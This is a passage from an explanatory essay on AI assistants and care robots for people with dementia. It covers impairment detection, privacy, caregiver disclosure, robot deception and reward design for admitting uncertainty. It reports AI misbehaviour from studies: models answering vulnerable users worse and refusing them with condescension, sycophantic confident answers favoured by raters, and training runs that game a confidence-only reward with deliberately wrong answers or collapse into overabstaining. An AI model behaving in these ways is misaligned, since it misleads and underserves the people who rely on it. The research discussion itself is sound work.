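How often the example detector's flags are correct depends heavily on how many users are impaired. If only 20 in 1,000 were impaired, as might be true of a general chatbot with many young users, it would flag 212 people, of whom 16 would be impaired. If 190 in 1,000 were impaired, about half of its flags would be correct.

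The last row is probably optimistic for home use. Most of the impaired speakers Huang's system detected scored in the range for mild to moderate impairment on a standard test, which made many of them easier to detect than someone with the first signs of decline. The network had averaged only 77% accuracy in cross-validation, when the team trained it on part of its data and tested it on the rest. Sensitivity in the individual studies behind the pooled speech figures also ranged widely, from about 44% to 96%.

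People at home don't describe pictures to their smart speakers. *SpeechDETECT*, another speech-analysis system, ranked impaired people above unimpaired ones 80% of the time on a standard set of recordings, but 70% of the time on mixed recordings of 30 seconds or less. The closest match to Margaret's situation is *Cog-TiPRO* (2025), which looked for signs of cognitive decline in the commands people gave a home voice assistant over 18 months. It had 15 participants, too few to give reliable error rates.

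Longer chatbot conversations may not help much either. Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, had a chatbot interview 153 people aged 55 or over about their lives and everyday difficulties. Their best text-based method classified 23 of 31 held-out participants correctly, while guessing "no decline" for everyone would have got 20 right. The method predicted whether people had said they believed they were declining, which a developer could learn by asking that one question.

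### Stigma, privacy and changing ability

A flag for possible dementia is sensitive health information even when it is wrong. It may frighten a user who learns of it, and an insurer or a relative who wants the user's house could misuse it. *Next generation preventive neurology* points out that speech screening could test anyone within range of a microphone. In Margaret's kitchen, that includes Anna and the neighbour. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* adds that people can come to see continuous recording as surveillance, and that caregivers may have their own concerns about it.

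*Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies*, a systematic review, found that some older people would accept less privacy under monitoring in exchange for safety and the chance to stay at home, but that preferences varied too much to generalise. A 73-year-old man interviewed for *I had eyes on me to help me* felt that tracking how he walked intruded on his privacy a little, but he had no concerns about how the device collected its data. If someone bought a speaker for reminders, neither finding justifies using it to test them for dementia without asking.

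*Digital assistive technologies for community-dwelling people with dementia* reports concern that products made specially for people with dementia may be stigmatising. Ordinary devices such as smartwatches may reduce stigma because so many people wear them, according to *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*.

A flag that is correct in the morning can be wrong by the evening. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) describes "sundowning", in which people with dementia become more confused, anxious or agitated late in the day. If Anna sets up the assistant with her mother, Margaret, at eleven in the morning, she may choose settings that assume Margaret can follow an explanation. But Margaret's tablets are due at seven in the evening, when she may be more confused. A setting chosen after a bad week can also restrict her too much on a good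 morning.

### What a model does with the information

Telling a model that a user is vulnerable may improve its wording but make its answers worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models short biographies of invented or anonymised users, followed by 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science.

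On the first set, all three models answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or weaker English. On the science questions, Claude Opus clearly did worse for less educated users, while GPT-4's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 44% of the time. In one, it declined because the subject seemed too far from the user's life in a small village.

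MIT News publicised the findings in February 2026, but the models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

A more recent study suggests that the way people write still matters. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 models writing tasks phrased with varying fluency. The models seldom copied spelling mistakes, but they wrote weaker text when requests were poorly organised. Improving one aspect of fluency by one point out of four raised answer quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. These effects are small, and the tasks did not test medical accuracy, but a confused person's request may be weak in several ways at once.

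Information about the user can also help a little. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) used a language model to score the safety of health and financial advice to users with different vulnerabilities, and no experts checked the scores. Advice to highly vulnerable users scored about 3 out of 7, and including as many as five facts about the user in the question raised this to almost 4.

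None of these teams studied people with dementia. Before a developer adds "has dementia" to a user's profile, it should ask the model the same health questions with and without the label. The facts in the answers, such as whether two medicines are safe together, should stay the same, and so should the refusals. The length and order of an answer can reasonably change.

### One plain design or a tailored one

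Supporters of a single design would give every user the same plain disclosure, with the safe action first and the reasons available on request. This would help the man just home from surgery and people with undiagnosed dementia, without the chatbot having to know that he is drowsy or that they are ill. Nobody would need to collect or store a label marking a user as cognitively impaired.

Supporters of tailoring can point to the interviews, where limited information suited one man with moderate impairment but would probably have annoyed the man with dizziness. Using one spoken design for everyone also fails people who can no longer follow speech. Kubota and colleagues explain that a robot can give spoken reminders to someone with early dementia, but must use physical cues or nonverbal sounds in the late stage.

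In the earlier example of 1,000 users, if a detector is used to choose who gets the plain version, 20 impaired people get the longer one by mistake. Giving everyone the plain version avoids this, and the 900 unimpaired users lose little as long as they can easily ask for more detail.

The harm from a false flag depends on what the flag changes. The 180 people flagged by mistake may never notice if the system only shortens its sentences, but if they have to get a relative's approval, they lose control of their own reminders because of the way they talk.

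Plain disclosure therefore seems the best default for everyone, with changes based on what the user does in the conversation. If Margaret repeats a question, the assistant can offer to ring Anna without concluding anything about Margaret's diagnosis. Meng and colleagues similarly propose that systems respond to slow replies, changed habits or signs of frustration. They did not test this approach, and a slow reply might only mean that the user was busy with something else. Restrictions on what a user may do need a firmer basis, such as the user's agreement or a proper assessment of their capacity to make the decision concerned.

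In advanced dementia, even a plain disclosure has to go to a caregiver.

### Supported decisions, substitute decisions and risk

Supported decision-making means helping a person make their own choice, for example by simplifying the information, reading it aloud or waiting for a better time of day. In substitute decision-making, someone else makes the choice. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, people must have all practicable help before anyone treats them as unable to decide, and an unwise choice does not prove that they are unable. If they still can't decide, someone else may decide for them in their best interests.

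The United Nations committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and argues that helping people make their own decisions should entirely replace making decisions for them. Critics reply that a person with advanced dementia may express no preference for anyone to support. In such cases, the committee says others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, which may differ from what seems best for their health. If Margaret had always hated being fussed over, this approach would give that more weight than a best-interests decision might.

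To support Margaret's decision, the assistant could tell her that it can't see whether she has taken her tablets, then ask whether she would like to check the box alone or with Anna on the phone. If a pharmacist and Anna decide that Margaret should skip tonight's dose, they are making a substitute decision. The app that required a second face before moving a reminder did something similar by default. Nothing in the interview study indicates that anyone had first judged the man unable to choose the time himself.

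Meng and colleagues also cite Tanis and Lewis on the "dignity of risk", the idea that people with cognitive disabilities should still be able to make choices and take reasonable risks. Disclosure is part of respecting that. If Margaret believes that the speaker watches her take her tablets, she hasn't chosen the risk of relying on it. Once she knows its limits, she can decide to manage her evenings with a pillbox and a reminder, even if Anna would prefer a nightly visit.

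How much risk is reasonable depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. If a pharmacist has confirmed that the timing of a tablet is flexible, Margaret should be able to move its reminder by an hour without permission. But if she might be taking a second dose of a blood thinner, the assistant should bring in another person even if she objects.

Caregivers may draw this line more cautiously than the person they care for. *Personalized Technological Support for Informal Caregivers of Older People with Dementia* reports that family caregivers often see no ethical dilemma when safety is at stake, and it recommends involving people with dementia in decisions about monitoring. Margaret should therefore be there when Anna chooses the settings. While Margaret can still explain her preferences, somebody should also record whom she would want contacted later, and about what.

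### When the caregiver is absent, mistaken or abusive

Benandi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *The Only Thing Certain About This is Uncertainty*, found that a single partner, typically the spouse, did most of the work of organising support for someone with mild cognitive impairment. Spouses are often old themselves and may fall ill or start forgetting things too, so the assistant needs a second contact and should check every few months that both contacts' numbers still work. If neither contact answers, a minor question can wait, as long as the assistant tells Margaret that nobody has seen it yet.

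Caregivers also make mistakes. Suppose Margaret says the doctor has stopped her white tablet, but the list Anna entered still includes it. A system that always trusts the caregiver would tell Margaret to take it. Instead, the system should tell both of them that their accounts conflict, and ask the pharmacy. Margaret's dementia makes her report less reliable, but she may have been the only one at the appointment.

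Abuse is the hardest case because the person who usually receives disclosures may be the abuser. Kubota and colleagues note that people with dementia are particularly susceptible to domestic and financial abuse, neglect and exploitation. A son who controls the assistant could read his mother's questions about her bank account or switch off the alerts to his sister. If his mother says that he is taking her money, the assistant must not tell him.

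The assistant can't tell whether the accusation is true. Dementia can cause false beliefs about theft, and an honest son could face an investigation because his mother has mislaid her purse. But she may also be right, and other people may already be dismissing her because of her diagnosis. The assistant should therefore offer to connect her with someone independent of the family, such as the local council's adult safeguarding team in England, and ring the emergency services if she is in immediate danger. No single caregiver should be able to remove the independent contact or delete the record of who changed a setting.

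### What the user must be told about sharing

Anna isn't entitled to know everything Margaret tells a machine just because she is Margaret's daughter. Margaret needs to know who receives a message, what it contains, what triggers it and how to stop it. A notice like "This conversation may be recorded" leaves most of that out. One man in the interview study was uneasy about such a notice because he didn't know what it meant. A notice like "If I'm not sure about your tablets, I'll tell Anna" is easier to follow.

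Margaret will probably forget an explanation given on the first day, so the assistant should tell her again each time it shares information about her. If she objects, it should respect her wishes on minor matters. If she could come to serious harm, it can contact someone anyway, but it should tell her it is doing so. If she lacks capacity, someone else may make the decision, but that doesn't justify keeping the sharing secret from her.

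People may say less when they know that what they say will be shared. Another man in the interview study said that he didn't dare say everything once he knew an app was recording him. Margaret might likewise hide a fall if she thought Anna would read about it and start looking at care homes. Sharing less is better than sharing in secret, so the assistant could send Anna only alerts about tablets and emergencies and keep the rest of the conversation private. Anna needs to know about this limit too, or she may take a week without messages as proof that her mother hasn't fallen.

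## Robots that seem alive: truthfulness and comfort in dementia care

Unlike a talking assistant, which can tell Margaret who will receive its messages, a robot cat makes no statements. But a woman with dementia who strokes it and feels it purr may believe she is looking after a living animal. Telling her it is a robot would be truthful but might upset her. Care staff faced much the same choice long before they had robots, whenever a resident asked for a husband who had died. The debate about robot animals therefore draws on dementia care as well as robot ethics.

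### How a robot can mislead without a false sentence

*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 studies in which 558 people with dementia met 21 different robots. Some of the robots imitated a living body, with a simulated heartbeat, blinking eyes or a slight sway that looked like breathing. Some seemed to want something, such as a robot dog that rolled onto its back to invite a tickle. Many resembled a familiar creature, with fur, a purr, a woman's voice or the large eyes of a baby. Few of these features involved words, although a humanoid robot called Ryan said it was feeling hungry.

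People often responded to the robots as they would to an animal or a child. One resident thought a switched-off robot might be sick, and another decided that a robot cat with a hard body must be injured. A woman with severe dementia tried to undress a crying baby robot, apparently to check its nappy. Others became distressed because a robot cat kept meowing and they couldn't give it what it seemed to want.

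Talking to a robot doesn't prove that someone believes it is alive, since people without dementia also talk to machines. One hospital patient told a robot seal that he loved it, then scratched its tummy and said that its batteries were in there. Beliefs can also change from day to day. A participant in another study treated a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others.

Wang and colleagues could not determine which features produce false beliefs, partly because most of the evidence comes from descriptions by researchers and caregivers. What people say about the robot probably matters too. Only seven of the 26 studies described how staff or researchers first presented it. In four they called it a robot, in two they left the question open, and in one they treated it like a human baby. None of the studies reported explaining the robot to participants afterwards.

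Removing a robot's lifelike behaviour doesn't always remove the belief that it is alive. In *Robot Dilemmas*, Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues describe a nursing-home resident whose robot cat was permanently off. She praised it for being so calm, and kept a bowl of water and some cat food for it in her room.

### When a false impression counts as deception

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that a robot deceives only if someone intends its design to make people believe it is a real human or animal. By that standard, the robot seal Paro deceives nobody, because it can comfort people without anyone intending them to take it for a real seal.

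Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, reply that people can be deceived without anyone intending it. For example, some care homes give people with dementia baby dolls that manufacturers made for children. Some residents take the dolls for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them. Sharkey and Sharkey argue that whether a deception is wrong depends on the harm it does, and that developers share responsibility for harmful false beliefs they should have foreseen. They would require manufacturers of care robots to prove that their products are safe and beneficial, much as drug companies must.

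Robert Sparrow had taken a stricter position in 2002. As Sharkey and Sharkey summarise it, an imaginary relationship with a robot is wrong in itself because people have a duty to see the world as it is. *In the hands of machines?* (2006), by Robert and Linda Sparrow, argued that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs, and that substituting them for real company is unethical. A duty to see the world accurately seems hard to apply to someone whose illness prevents her from doing so, but it could still apply to the people who build the robot and give it to her.

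At the other extreme is Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*. He counts a robot's signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves some ulterior purpose, either the robot's own or that of someone behind it. He then distinguishes three subjects a robot can deceive people about:

- the outside world, such as the state of a patient's health
- a capacity or feeling that the robot appears to have but lacks
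- a capacity that the robot has but conceals, such as a camera that keeps recording while its eyes look away

Most critics of companion robots worry about the robots' apparent feelings, but Danaher thinks these usually involve no deception. Nobody can observe another mind directly, so we judge whether other people care about us by what they do, and he argues that we should judge robots the same way. On this view, a robot's display of affection is suspect when it is inconsistent with the rest of the robot's behaviour, not merely because it comes from a machine. For example, painted eyes don't show that a robot can see, but an observer could check by asking it to describe her clothes.

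This test suits an observer who can investigate and remember the results. Such an observer would soon see a robot cat fail it by meowing for food but never eating, while a woman with dementia may never notice. Danaher is harsher about robots that hide what they can do. He calls this a form of betrayal when the user has come to treat the robot as a companion. A furry robot cat with a hidden microphone would be a clear example.

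Wang and colleagues borrow Danaher's broad definition, in which a robot deceives by creating a misleading impression, but they don't accept his reassurance about apparent feelings. They argue that the important difference is whether the user knows she is pretending. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to a magic show, in which performer and audience create the illusion together. Someone who knows the cat is a robot and enjoys fussing over it anyway is like that audience, but someone who no longer knows it is a robot has not agreed to any performance. Telling these two people apart is difficult, especially when the same person can be in either state on the same day.

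### The argument over therapeutic lies

A therapeutic lie is a false statement made to a person with dementia for that person's benefit. Such lies are common, though that doesn't justify them. Redmalm and colleagues cite a British survey in which only 1.8% of nursing-home staff said they never lied to residents, and another in which 69% of psychiatrists said they had lied to patients with dementia.

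The main argument for lying is that the truth can cause pointless distress. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, give the example of a person who asks where a dead parent is and a caregiver who answers, "they'll come tomorrow". If the caregiver told the truth, the person might grieve as if for the first time, forget the conversation and ask again. The standard advice in the early stages of dementia is to remind people of the date, where they are and their circumstances, but these reminders may upset them later on.

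An assistant nurse told Redmalm and colleagues that it would be "cruel" to keep showing residents the battery slot under a robot's fur, like a cinemagoer who insists on explaining the special effects. Her argument is a good reason not to correct residents repeatedly, but it doesn't by itself justify telling them something false, because staff may be able to comfort them in other ways.

The case against lying rests on respect and trust. People with dementia depend on their caregivers for much of what they know about their situation, and a caregiver who lies has decided for them what they can bear. The person may also discover the lie. An assistant nurse had heard from a colleague about staff who handed a resident a robot cat as if it were alive. The resident noticed that its ears felt like plastic and suggested taking it to a vet. When she realised it was a robot, she asked, "Why are you trying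 to trick me?"

Lies told for the resident's benefit can also turn into lies told for convenience. Staff said that, to get residents into the shower, they told them visitors would soon arrive. Redmalm and colleagues regard such routine lies as a possible sign that a care home has wider problems.

Many positions in this debate hold that caregivers should avoid deception unless it is needed to prevent harm. Wang and colleagues describe a ranking by Dresser that starts with distraction and redirection and ends with outright lies, which are acceptable only as a last resort to protect the person from physical or psychological harm. The Newcastle Model, a British approach to distress in dementia, also permits lies if caregivers use them sparingly and in the person's interest. Whether a lie is justified then depends largely on what counts as harm. An hour of panic that nothing else will calm may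 be enough, but a moment's disappointment about a cat is probably too little.

Another approach is to ask what the person would have wanted when she could still decide. Many people might not choose to be deceived. In an American survey that Clara Berridge and colleagues published in 2023, most respondents were uncomfortable with being allowed to believe that an artificial companion was human. Mistaking a toy cat for a real one is a smaller error, so the same people might accept that. Cox and colleagues cite a study of nursing homes in which people worried about residents mistaking robot pets for real animals, but most became comfortable with the robots after seeing them in use. However, they were judging the deception of other people. A family could instead ask someone in early dementia what she would prefer.

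The case against letting a robot tell therapeutic lies itself is stronger. Cox and colleagues point out that the robot would have to work out who can't bear the truth and when, and find new lies as the old ones stopped working. A nurse who has known a resident for years can misjudge this too, but her mistake affects one person, whereas a company's software could repeat it in thousands of homes. Cox and colleagues also summarise Andreas Matthias's proposed conditions for such lies, which must serve the patient's best interests, increase her autonomy, do no harm and be transparent. The last condition is hard to meet because a lie usually works only if the listener doesn't recognise it. Telling the patient's family about the lies would protect her somewhat, but she would still be deceived.

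### Three middle courses, and where deception can hide

Caregivers can often avoid both a blunt correction and a lie by responding to the feeling behind a question, redirecting the conversation or not volunteering that the animal is a robot. These responses can be honest, but they can also hide a deception. Caregivers can check by asking whether the response would still work if the person knew the facts.

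| Middle course | Would still work if she knew | Depends on her not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the feeling | "You sound worried." | "Don't worry, she's feeling better now." |
| Redirecting | "Did you have a cat at home?" | "Do you know where this child came from?" |
| Not volunteering | Sitting quietly with her while she strokes the cat | Replacing a broken robot with an identical one and saying nothing |

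The question about the child comes from a study in the review by Wang and colleagues. A woman with dementia asked whether the robot seal was a seal, and her relative replied with this question. The woman guessed that it had come from somewhere cold. Her relative had said nothing false, but had implied that the robot was a living creature with a birthplace and had not answered the woman's direct question.

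In one of the homes that Redmalm and colleagues studied, a resident was so attached to her robot dog that a nurse expected "chaos" if anyone took it away. When it needed cleaning or broke down, staff swapped it for another of the same model. They never told her an outright lie, but the plan relied on her believing she had the same dog throughout. It may still have been the kindest choice, but staff should justify it as they would a lie, because it was meant to have the same effect.

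### What happens in care homes

The Swedish Medical Ethics Council says that nobody should lead patients to believe a robot has capabilities it lacks. Redmalm and colleagues interviewed 93 people working at 13 nursing homes between 2022 and 2024, and visited eight of the homes. Only a few of the care workers said they consistently told residents what the robots were. One of those few said "you could be introducing this [robot] cat several times a day", because residents forgot.

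Most found this impractical and played along, stroking the robots and speaking softly to them. Some went further. A nurse said she might ask a resident, "Have you fed it today then?", and hear that the cat had eaten a great deal. Staff in one home created the false belief themselves by gently tossing robot cats into residents' laps so that the cats seemed to be seeking contact.

Staff also had reason to make the robots less lifelike. In a few homes, the barking and meowing stressed some residents because they felt they had to respond every time. Staff muted the robots or turned them off, and found that residents enjoyed them just as much.

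In *Playful framings of social robots in dementia care*, Iversen, Persson and Redmalm (2024) analysed 211 minutes of video from two Swedish care homes. The recordings show how conversations unfolded, which interviews with staff can't show directly. They examined 20 moments in which people worked out together how to treat a robot animal, and found playfulness in 18 of them.

In one recording, a caregiver brings a robot cat to Lisbet, who arrived the day before, and says only, "Have you seen, Lisbet". Lisbet asks whether it is alive. The caregiver holds it out without answering, and Lisbet looks at it, touches it and says, "No." She then strokes the cat and calls it beautiful. Letting her examine the robot worked as a disclosure and let her reach the conclusion herself. It would not have worked for someone who examined the cat and thought it was alive.

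Iversen and colleagues conclude that vagueness can help people play together, and that strict transparency may hinder this. But not everyone wants to play. When another resident, Sigrid, asked Cristina whether the robot dog was hers, Cristina refused to answer "such stupid questions". The caregiver changed the subject to dogs they had owned, and later joked that the robot was flirting with Cristina, who smiled. The researchers treat this as a skilful repair, but warn that caregivers can push playfulness on people who have the right to refuse it.

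The recordings cover only people with mild to moderate dementia, in situations that caregivers considered suitable for filming. The researchers saw no problems caused by deception, but a few friendly sessions were unlikely to capture someone discovering a lie. They also accept that transparency is probably necessary when a conversation is meant to give information.

### Attachment to an emotional robot

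A person who believes that a robot has feelings may become attached to it and suffer when it breaks. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) looked for these effects over eight sessions in four weeks, using Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot, as a learning companion. They analysed data from 14 residents of two retirement villages. Ten met both an emotional and an unemotional version of the robot, and four met only the unemotional one.

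The emotional displays made no apparent difference to how attached people became, how they saw the robot or whether they accepted it. The researchers describe attachment as low to medium, although they list two of the 14 participants as highly attached. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

It also provides little evidence about dementia, because participants described themselves as healthy and the researchers excluded two people with low scores on a cognitive test. Four weeks of lessons are very different from living with a robot pet. One resident in the review by Wang and colleagues screamed and went looking for her robot dog when staff took it away to clean it and change the battery.

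### Joan's cat and Arthur's fall

Suppose Joan, who lives in a care home, has a robot cat and asks a nurse whether it is hungry. Arthur, who has early dementia and lives alone, asks his talking robot whether it will fetch help if he falls. It can ring his son when he asks, but it can't detect a fall. The table applies each position to the two cases.

| Position | Is Joan's cat hungry? | Will Arthur's robot fetch help? |
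|---|---|---|
| Robert Sparrow | Tell her it is a machine, even if she loses some comfort | Tell him it can't detect a fall |
| Sharkey and Sharkey | Correct her if the belief is likely to harm her | Correct him, because he overestimates the robot |
| Danaher | The meow isn't deceptive just because a machine makes it, but a cat that never eats shows little sign of real hunger | "Yes" would be deceptive, because the robot's behaviour wouldn't match it |
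| Newcastle Model | "She's had plenty" may be acceptable if it spares Joan distress | Don't lie, because a false "yes" wouldn't serve his interests |
| Dresser | Distract or redirect her first, and lie only to prevent harm | Don't lie, because the lie could cause the harm |
| Swedish Medical Ethics Council | Don't lead her to think it can feel hunger | Tell him what it can and can't do |
| Iversen and colleagues | Let her decide how to treat the cat | Give him the information plainly |

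The positions disagree about Joan but agree about Arthur. Danaher's reasoning fits Arthur's case least well. Danaher would look for evidence in the robot's other behaviour, but Arthur may not see the behaviour that matters until he is lying on the floor.

The nurse could tell Joan, "She doesn't need any food. Would you like to hold her?" This is true, it settles the worry, and it would still make sense if Joan knew the cat was a robot. If Joan asks whether the cat is real, the nurse should tell her or let her examine it, as Lisbet did. If the answer upsets her and she soon forgets it, the nurse has little reason to repeat it every time Joan strokes the cat.

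Arthur's robot should say, "No. I can't tell if you fall. Shout 'ring Tom' and I'll call your son." Arthur may forget this or be unable to shout, so Tom also needs to know that the robot can't detect falls, and he should arrange a proper fall alarm. A legal notice that the robot is an AI would not help Arthur, who already knows he is talking to a machine.

### Why a false belief about safety is different

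A false belief can still comfort someone. Joan feels calmer with a cat on her lap whether or not the cat is alive. Arthur's belief may help him sleep, but it is useful only if it is true. He may leave his alarm pendant in a drawer because of it, and if he is wrong, he would find out too late to correct the mistake. Tom might make the same mistake and stop ringing in the evenings.

The argument from distress is also weaker here. If the truth frightens Arthur, Tom can deal with the reason for his fear by giving him an alarm that works, whereas nobody can bring Joan's cat to life.

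Some people reject this distinction because they think comforting deceptions are serious too. Sparrow thinks Joan is wrong about whether another creature needs her, and that this matters in her life. Redmalm and colleagues acknowledge the view that lies about robots are less serious than lies about treatment, but reply that play and entertainment are central to residents' relationships. The woman who noticed the plastic ears was hurt even though she was in no physical danger.

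A more practical objection is that comforting beliefs can be dangerous. In one study that Wang and colleagues reviewed, a resident on a puréed diet enjoyed feeding her robot cat. If Joan gives the cat half her lunch every day, she may lose weight. Sharkey and Sharkey add that someone who thinks a robot is a friend may follow its bad advice, and that relatives may visit less because they assume the robot is enough company. The features that make a robot comforting can also make it seem more capable. If Arthur's robot tells him in a warm voice that it cares about him, he has some reason to expect it to help him when he falls.

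This objection shows that caregivers can't permanently classify a belief by its subject. They need to ask what the person, or anyone else, is doing because of it. Staff can leave Joan's belief about her cat alone while it leads only to stroking and conversation. Once she starts giving away her food, they have to step in, though they could begin by serving her lunch away from the cat.

A false belief about safety can be harmful even when there is a reliable backup. If Arthur thinks the robot will call for help when he falls, he might take off his fall alarm because the robot seems to be enough. And if the alarm works, the truth is reassuring anyway: "I can't tell if you fall, but your wristband can."

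## Training models to disclose their limits

Arthur's robot should tell him that it can't detect a fall, and Margaret's assistant should tell her that it doesn't know whether she took her tablets. Whether a language model gives such answers depends largely on what its developer rewards during training, and the usual rewards favour confident guesses.

### Why guessing pays

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers score its answers and adjust it to produce more answers like those that score well.

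Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace confident falsehoods to both stages of training. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training documents appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. A model has even less to go on when asked about Margaret's tablets tonight, because the documents contain nothing about them.

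Post-training could teach a model to admit such gaps, but the tests that developers compete on discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

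Human raters can add to the problem. Many developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions to train the chatbot. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the second model learns this bias. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. If Margaret asks "I've had my tablets, haven't I?", both preferences favour "Yes, you have."

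Kalai and colleagues note that training on human preferences has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. But raters can look those up, and they have no way to check what a model says about Margaret's pillbox.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence target, t, and deduct points for wrong answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is

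p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than the confidence target, t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer. Under ordinary marking, the 60% guess would have an expected score of 0.6.

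The researchers want the target in the instructions so that one model can follow different targets. Margaret's assistant could use a low target for questions about television programmes and a high one for questions about tablets. Ideally, the researchers would base penalties on the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and its users. That objection is fair for a general test, but the maker of a medication assistant knows both, so it could ask pharmacists to set the penalties.

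The zero for "I don't know" is harder to defend in Margaret's case, because if the assistant admits ignorance and stops there, she still has to decide about the tablets. But deducting 1 point for an unhelpful "I don't know" would encourage the guesses the scheme was meant to prevent. With the penalty for errors still at 3, answering would become worthwhile at 50% confidence instead of 75%. It would be better to add a fourth outcome with a positive score, such as "I can't tell, so look in tonight's compartment".

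### When a model learns to say nothing

A reward scheme that looks sound on paper can still fail in training. One common method has the model attempt the same question several times, then reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. *CalibraRL* (2026) explains that if all the attempts earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that has started to abstain on every attempt may therefore never learn to answer, even when it could.

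*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents this kind of collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal. It acknowledges that some teams have trained models successfully with three-way rewards, so collapse is not inevitable.

*EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on models that search for evidence, describes a model that learned to abstain too often. The model lost only 0.1 points for a wrong answer, so it should have answered whenever it had more than about a 9% chance of being right. Yet within 50 training steps it was abstaining on 61–79% of the questions it could have answered. The cause was a standard adjustment that divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the spread turns the 0.1-point difference into a strong push towards abstaining. Subtracting the average without dividing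 by the spread avoided the problem.

Other teams vary the reward for abstaining by question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) first estimates how often the model gets each training question right. The reward for abstaining is small if the model usually answers the question correctly, and almost as large as the reward for a right answer if the model nearly always gets it wrong. *CalibraRL* makes a similar estimate from the model's attempts during training.

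It is uncertain how well developers can control the threshold after training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that fixed one penalty or trained a separate model for each penalty, and reports that its own method gives fine control over the target. But in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), making the reward depend on the requested target gave a small average gain that varied between training runs and could have been due to chance. Raising the target from 65% to 85% reduced the share of trivia questions answered by only 2 percentage points. A developer who sets a strict target for questions about medicines should therefore check that the model answers fewer doubtful questions.

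### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, then score both. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the model's stated confidence. This penalty is the Brier score from the earlier health chatbot example.

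Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | If right (60%) | If wrong (40%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 | 0 − 0.8² = −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 − 0² = 1 | 0 − 1² = −1 | 0.20 |

A model with a 60% chance of being right gets the highest average reward by stating 60%. Any other figure lowers that average by the square of its distance from the true chance, so stating 20% lowers it as much as stating 100%. The reward therefore discourages needless doubt as well as overconfidence.

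Developers need to reward correct answers as well as accurate confidence. If they reward only accurate confidence, a model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this happening. With a reward based on the Brier score alone, calibration was almost perfect but accuracy fell to 0.6%. Rewarding correctness alone gave 44% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.46, while the best combined reward gave 72% and 0.06.

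Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

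| Reward used in training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On familiar questions, the confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The results on unfamiliar subjects, in the last column, matter more for health products. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse on these subjects. The confidence reward halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. A model that states 80% confidence but is right 59% of the time has an error of that size. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers.

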